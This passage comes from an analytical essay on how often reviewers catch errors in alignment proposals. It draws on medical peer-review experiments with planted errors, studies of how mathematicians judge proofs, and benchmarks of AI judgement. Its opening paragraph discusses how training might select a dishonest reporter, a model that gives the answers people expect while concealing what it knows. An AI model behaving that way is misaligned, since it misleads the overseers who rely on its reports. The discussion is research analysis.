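The best defence of the method is that training searches for whatever scores well rather than drawing at random from possible situations. If a dishonest reporter needs less computation than an honest one and scores just as well, training may find it even if most reporters are honest. The failure would also be hard to notice, since the reporter would give the answers people expected. This justifies looking for such cases, but it doesn't show that they are common. ARC itself said that they "may or may not come up in practice".

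Researchers have since begun to study the question in real models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the most common approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks, which is reasonable in some settings but gives no guarantee. Experiments can measure how often a method works on the models tested, which the builder-breaker game does not do. The worst-case problem still seems to be open at the end of 2026.

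BoMAI remains a theoretical design, although *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) continued the work. Cohen and colleagues called the original "wildly intractable" and compared it to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that preceded practical chess and Go programs. Anyone who builds a practical version will have to replace its exhaustive search with approximations. As Cohen told his commenters, each approximation will need a new check, because it might bring back the dangerous models that the original design was meant to exclude.

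## What studies of reviewing have measured

Cohen's critics won eight prizes, but nobody can say what share of the faults in his work they found, because the total is unknown. Histories of famous errors have the same gap, since they include only cases where somebody found the fault, such as Dai's two buttons, Harms's minus sign and the resampling theorem. Suppose that a hundred published proposals contain a serious error. A history describing the eight most interesting cases would look much the same whether readers had caught 90 of the errors or only ten.

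Harms's flaw went unnoticed for seventeen months and the contradiction in Gödel's axioms for about four decades. Averaging such delays is misleading in the same way, because the average leaves out every error that nobody has found yet. Case histories also provide little evidence about false alarms, because people rarely write up an objection that turned out to be wrong.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, an experimenter has to know where the errors are, so researchers at medical journals have planted them.

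### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two. Neither removing the authors' names from the paper nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found. One group of reviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the number they found wasn't significantly different either.

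A larger experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Not everyone replied each time. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review, each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers.

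| Paper | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major errors | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major errors | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major errors | 3.0 | 33% |

After the first paper, some of the *BMJ* reviewers attended a training session, some worked through a self-taught package and the rest got no training. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon after training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed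 ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The error *BMJ* reviewers spotted most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Finding the error may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or reviewers who disliked the paper may have looked harder for errors.

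Some evidence suggests that a paper's conclusion affects how hard reviewers look for errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Some received a paper reporting that a treatment made a difference, and others received the same paper with a finding of no difference. Those who received the no-difference version found more errors and gave the identical methods lower scores. People who write or read alignment proposals may have the same bias. Harms's formula seemed to recommend obedience, the answer he wanted. When Gillen's program gave him an unwelcome answer, he spent a full day looking for the mistake.

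Using several reviewers helps, but probably less than the average reviewer's success rate would suggest, because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together find about 64%. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy enough for 50% of reviewers to find, and the other half are so hard that only 8% find them. The average reviewer still finds 29%, but three together find only about 55%, including 22% of the hard ones.

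### How far a medical paper resembles a proof

A reviewer of a medical study can't check from the report that the nurses followed the protocol, and has to take a good deal on trust. With a proof, an expert with enough time can check the whole argument from the page, apart from the results it borrows. One might therefore expect referees in mathematics to catch more errors.

Mathematics referees seem to spend longer on a paper than referees in other disciplines. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people who edit or publish mathematics journals and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. His interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, and one said that 50 hours was not unusual. In other disciplines, reported times range from two to six hours. Because the work is so slow, editors of mathematics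 journals usually ask only one referee to do it.

There are also reasons to expect referees in mathematics to catch less. A medical reviewer can use a checklist to look for familiar mistakes, such as a biased way of assigning patients, but a false step in a new proof may be unlike any mistake the referee has seen. Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees also said they don't read line by line, but look for the few places where the argument could fail and work through those in detail. One said that some parts "would seem so plausible that I could do them if I wanted", and left those unchecked.

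This is a sensible way to use ten hours, but it misses errors in steps that look routine. The resampling theorem failed at such a step, where a small KL divergence was replaced with its second-order approximation. That replacement is standard, and a referee who recognised it might well have gone on to the next line. Gillen and Harwood read every line and still missed the error until their program's output contradicted the theorem.

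Referees told Greiffenhagen that they rarely find a plain mistake and more often ask the author to explain a step they can't follow. The author usually can, but occasionally has to withdraw the paper. Referees also tend to trust authors with a good record, but less when those authors write outside their field. Hiding authors' names did not change how many weaknesses Godlee's medical reviewers found, but it might matter more in mathematics, where a referee decides which steps to skip. The American Mathematical Society began hiding names at two of its journals in 2022.

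This evidence all comes from interviews, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. Nobody seems to have planted errors in research-level proofs and sent them to referees, as Godlee and Schroter did with medical papers. The medical detection rate of about 30% is a reason not to assume that an expert who has read a proof has found its errors, but it isn't an estimate for mathematics.

### Using examples on a doubtful step

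Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments in number theory, some supposedly by students and others by colleagues. In total, the mathematicians had 225 opportunities to accept or reject an assertion.

| What the mathematician did | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Accepted the assertion at once | 122 |
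| Accepted it after reasoning from general properties | 48 |
| Accepted it after looking only at examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after some other reasoning | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

Even among the 48 acceptances based on general reasoning, the mathematician worked out something close to a proof in only 15. The 19 that relied on examples are more surprising, because mathematicians don't accept examples as proof of a general statement. In seven of these, the mathematician worked through one case and saw that the same reasoning would cover all the others. In six, the mathematician looked for a counterexample and found none. In four, the examples suggested a pattern, and in the last two a single example was enough.

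One of the proofs adds up the divisors of a number n by pairing each divisor d below √n with n/d. A mathematician who didn't understand this step tried n = 8. The pairs 1 + 8 and 2 + 4 add up to 15, the correct total. He then saw that the step works because one member of each pair is always below the square root and the other above it.

The proof was about numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 8 isn't one of them. This did no harm, because the step needs only the weaker condition that n is not a perfect square. Testing 9 would have been more informative, because it shows why that condition is needed. The divisors of 9 are 1, 3 and 9, which add up to 13, but the only pair is 1 + 9 = 10, because 3 has no partner except itself.

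Another mathematician wondered whether every positive whole number is a power of 2 multiplied by an odd number. He tried the powers of 2, then some odd numbers, and finally 6, an even number that isn't a power of 2. These examples covered each kind of number that might have caused trouble. According to the transcript, however, he described 6 as "2 cubed times 3", which is 24, and then accepted the statement. The slip didn't matter because the statement is true, but a person who expects an example to work may not check it carefully.

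A failed search for a counterexample can be weak evidence even when it covers many cases. For example, 1141n² + 1 is a perfect square for some positive whole numbers n, but the smallest is greater than 10^25. The mathematicians in Weber's study presumably knew about such cases. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or may have wanted only enough confidence to keep reading.

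These figures don't show how often an example exposes a bad step. Weber analysed how the mathematicians came to accept 77 assertions they had doubted, but did not do the same for the 20 they rejected. The mathematicians also spent at most twenty minutes on each proof, and one of them said examples are easier to use in number theory than in his own field, topology.

### What mathematicians report and what their eyes do

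*Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 2014) reports a survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. The mathematicians said they commonly study how steps of a published proof apply to specific examples. They also said they read published proofs mainly for insight and not to check them, so the usual purpose of working an example is to understand a result they already believe. Their answers to other questions suggested that refereeing is a substantially different activity.

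Such reports may not be accurate. In the same survey, 92% agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it properly. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, had used a camera system to record where 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students looked while judging six short proofs. If the mathematicians had skimmed first, they would have looked at the last line early, but on average they first reached it after half of their total reading time.

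Critics objected that the proofs were too short for skimming to be useful, and Inglis and Alcock (2018) later recalled agreeing that research proofs are much longer. The disagreement about skimming remains open, but it is also a reason for caution about the reported use of examples, because the survey did not observe the mathematicians at work.

In the recordings, students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests that they were trying to find out why one line follows from another.

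### When experts disagree about a proof

Inglis and Alcock also asked their readers whether each proof was valid. The first four were student-written proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

| Proof | Accepted by mathematicians (of 12) | Accepted by students (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorrect algebra and a confused division into cases | 0 | 9 |
| 2. A proof by contradiction, awkwardly written | 7 | 11 |
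| 3. The main step has no explanation | 5 | 4 |
| 4. The proof assumes its conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c | 6 | 11 |
| 6. There are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

All 12 mathematicians rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes. Many students accepted them, although trying small numbers is enough to expose the errors in two.

The first proof contains the equation (3n + 1)² = 3n(n + 2) + 1, and its conclusion is that this number is divisible by 3. With n = 1, the left side is 16 and the right side is 10, and neither is divisible by 3.

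The sixth proof starts with a supposedly complete list of the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying these primes together and adding 4 gives another number with a remainder of 1. The next step is the claim that any such number has a prime factor with the same remainder. If 5 is the only prime on the list, the new number is 5 + 4 = 9. But 9 = 3 × 3, and 3 leaves a remainder of 3. There are infinitely many primes with a remainder of 1, so 9 is only a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense.

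Inglis and Alcock didn't ask anyone to try examples, so their results don't show whether the students would have done better if they had.

Examples are less helpful for the proofs that divided the mathematicians. The third proof goes directly from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n". This step is correct because 3 is prime. It would fail for 4, which divides 6 × 6 = 36 but doesn't divide 6. The example shows that the proof needs a reason it doesn't give, but readers still have to decide whether a student may leave that reason out. Weber's eight mathematicians disagreed about this. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the student's class had already proved.

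The fifth proof finds the integral of 1/x by starting from the formula for other powers of x and taking a limit. A numerical check supports the conclusion. For x = 2 and a power of -0.999, the proof's formula gives 0.6934, close to ln(2) = 0.6931. But one of the mathematicians who discussed the proof was worried that it never defines logarithms or the exponential function. Under some definitions, the argument might assume what it is meant to prove, and checking more numbers wouldn't rule that out.

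Inglis and Alcock consider two explanations for the disagreements. Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others noticed, in which case they should quickly agree once they discuss the proof. Or the mathematicians may have different standards for what a proof can leave unsaid.

A larger study suggests that standards do differ. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians a single argument from undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially about its validity. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Oversights alone wouldn't easily explain that pattern, unless applied mathematicians are more careless. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, which could mean some had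 noticed a definite problem.

Experts agree more about some kinds of argument than others. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study in which Weber and Czocher asked nearly 100 mathematicians to judge five arguments. Almost all accepted two ordinary textbook proofs, and all rejected an argument based only on examples. But 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted one consisting of a picture.

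Formal alignment proposals often mix algebra with informal argument and depend heavily on the informal parts. Experts may well disagree about them at least as often as they do about undergraduate calculus. Anyone counting the errors that reviewers find in such proposals would first have to decide what counts as an error. A misplaced sign clearly does, but in a case like Bomb, people who agree on the arithmetic disagree about whether the result is a fault.

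### Finding an error and judging a proposal

The most prestigious mathematics journals often judge a paper's importance separately from its correctness. According to Greiffenhagen, their editors first ask several people, often senior ones, for a quick opinion on the paper's importance. Only if the answers are favourable do they ask someone, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs. One editor was willing to let authors suggest who checks the proofs, even a close colleague, because correctness is nearly objective, but wouldn't accept a colleague's opinion on importance.

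The two questions are also distinct in alignment research. Anyone can check that Harms's formula ranks ruin above obedience, but it takes judgement to decide whether researchers should keep working on corrigibility as an AI's only goal now that the formula has failed.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI models on this second kind of question in *TASTE* (August 2026). They used 92 pairs of safety proposals that experts had compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

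Guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The best model's 60% is therefore only about two standard deviations above guessing, and Wang's results give no reason to think that newer models have improved. People agreed with the experts' choices only 77% of the time, so either the choices are sometimes wrong or the question sometimes has no clear answer.

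AI models have done better at finding definite faults, such as the counterexample to the stronger claim about natural latents. A person can check a counterexample with a few sums, which isn't possible for a model's preference for one proposal over another. But as with other case histories, people remember the errors that a model found, and usually nobody knows how many it missed.

### A comparison nobody seems to have run

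Researchers have measured how many planted errors medical reviewers find, and have watched mathematicians judge short proofs. Nobody seems to have compared ways of checking proposals by giving the same flawed ones to several groups of reviewers. In such an experiment, one group could read as usual, a second could work through a numerical example, a third could try to break the proposal for a cash prize, and others could run a computer search or write the proof in Lean. Every group would need the same amount of time, and the experimenters would have to include some sound proposals to count false alarms.

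Even a simple version would need about 180 reviews, split equally between two groups. This assumes that ordinary readers find a planted error 30% of the time, as in the medical experiments, that working an example raises this to 50%, and that the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty people reviewing six proposals each could provide these reviews, though the experimenters would want somewhat more people because reviews by the same person aren't independent.

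Few people work on these proposals full-time, but finding many of the errors requires only algebra and probability, so mathematicians and students could serve as reviewers. At two hours per review and $100 an hour, the reviewers would cost $36,000, about an eighth of what the Alignment Research Center awarded in its contest.

A method that takes less work estimates the number of missed errors from the overlap between two reviewers. Suppose one reviewer finds six errors and another finds four, including two that the first also found. The second reviewer found a third of the errors the first one found, so perhaps her four are a third of the total, which would then be 12. Together they have found eight, so about four remain unfound. This estimate will usually be too low, because both reviewers are more likely to find the easy errors. The method also requires them to work separately, which commenters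 on a public forum thread don't do.

Choosing which errors to plant would be harder than finding reviewers. An experimenter can easily change a sign or delete a condition, but Harms's mistake was in the idea behind his formula. Experimenters could instead use real errors, giving the original version of UDT1, the 2024 power formula or the resampling theorem to readers who hadn't seen them before, much as one of Harms's readers suggested when he asked for an exercise. That would be a more realistic test, but it would include only errors that somebody has found, so it would leave out any that are too difficult for today's reviewers.
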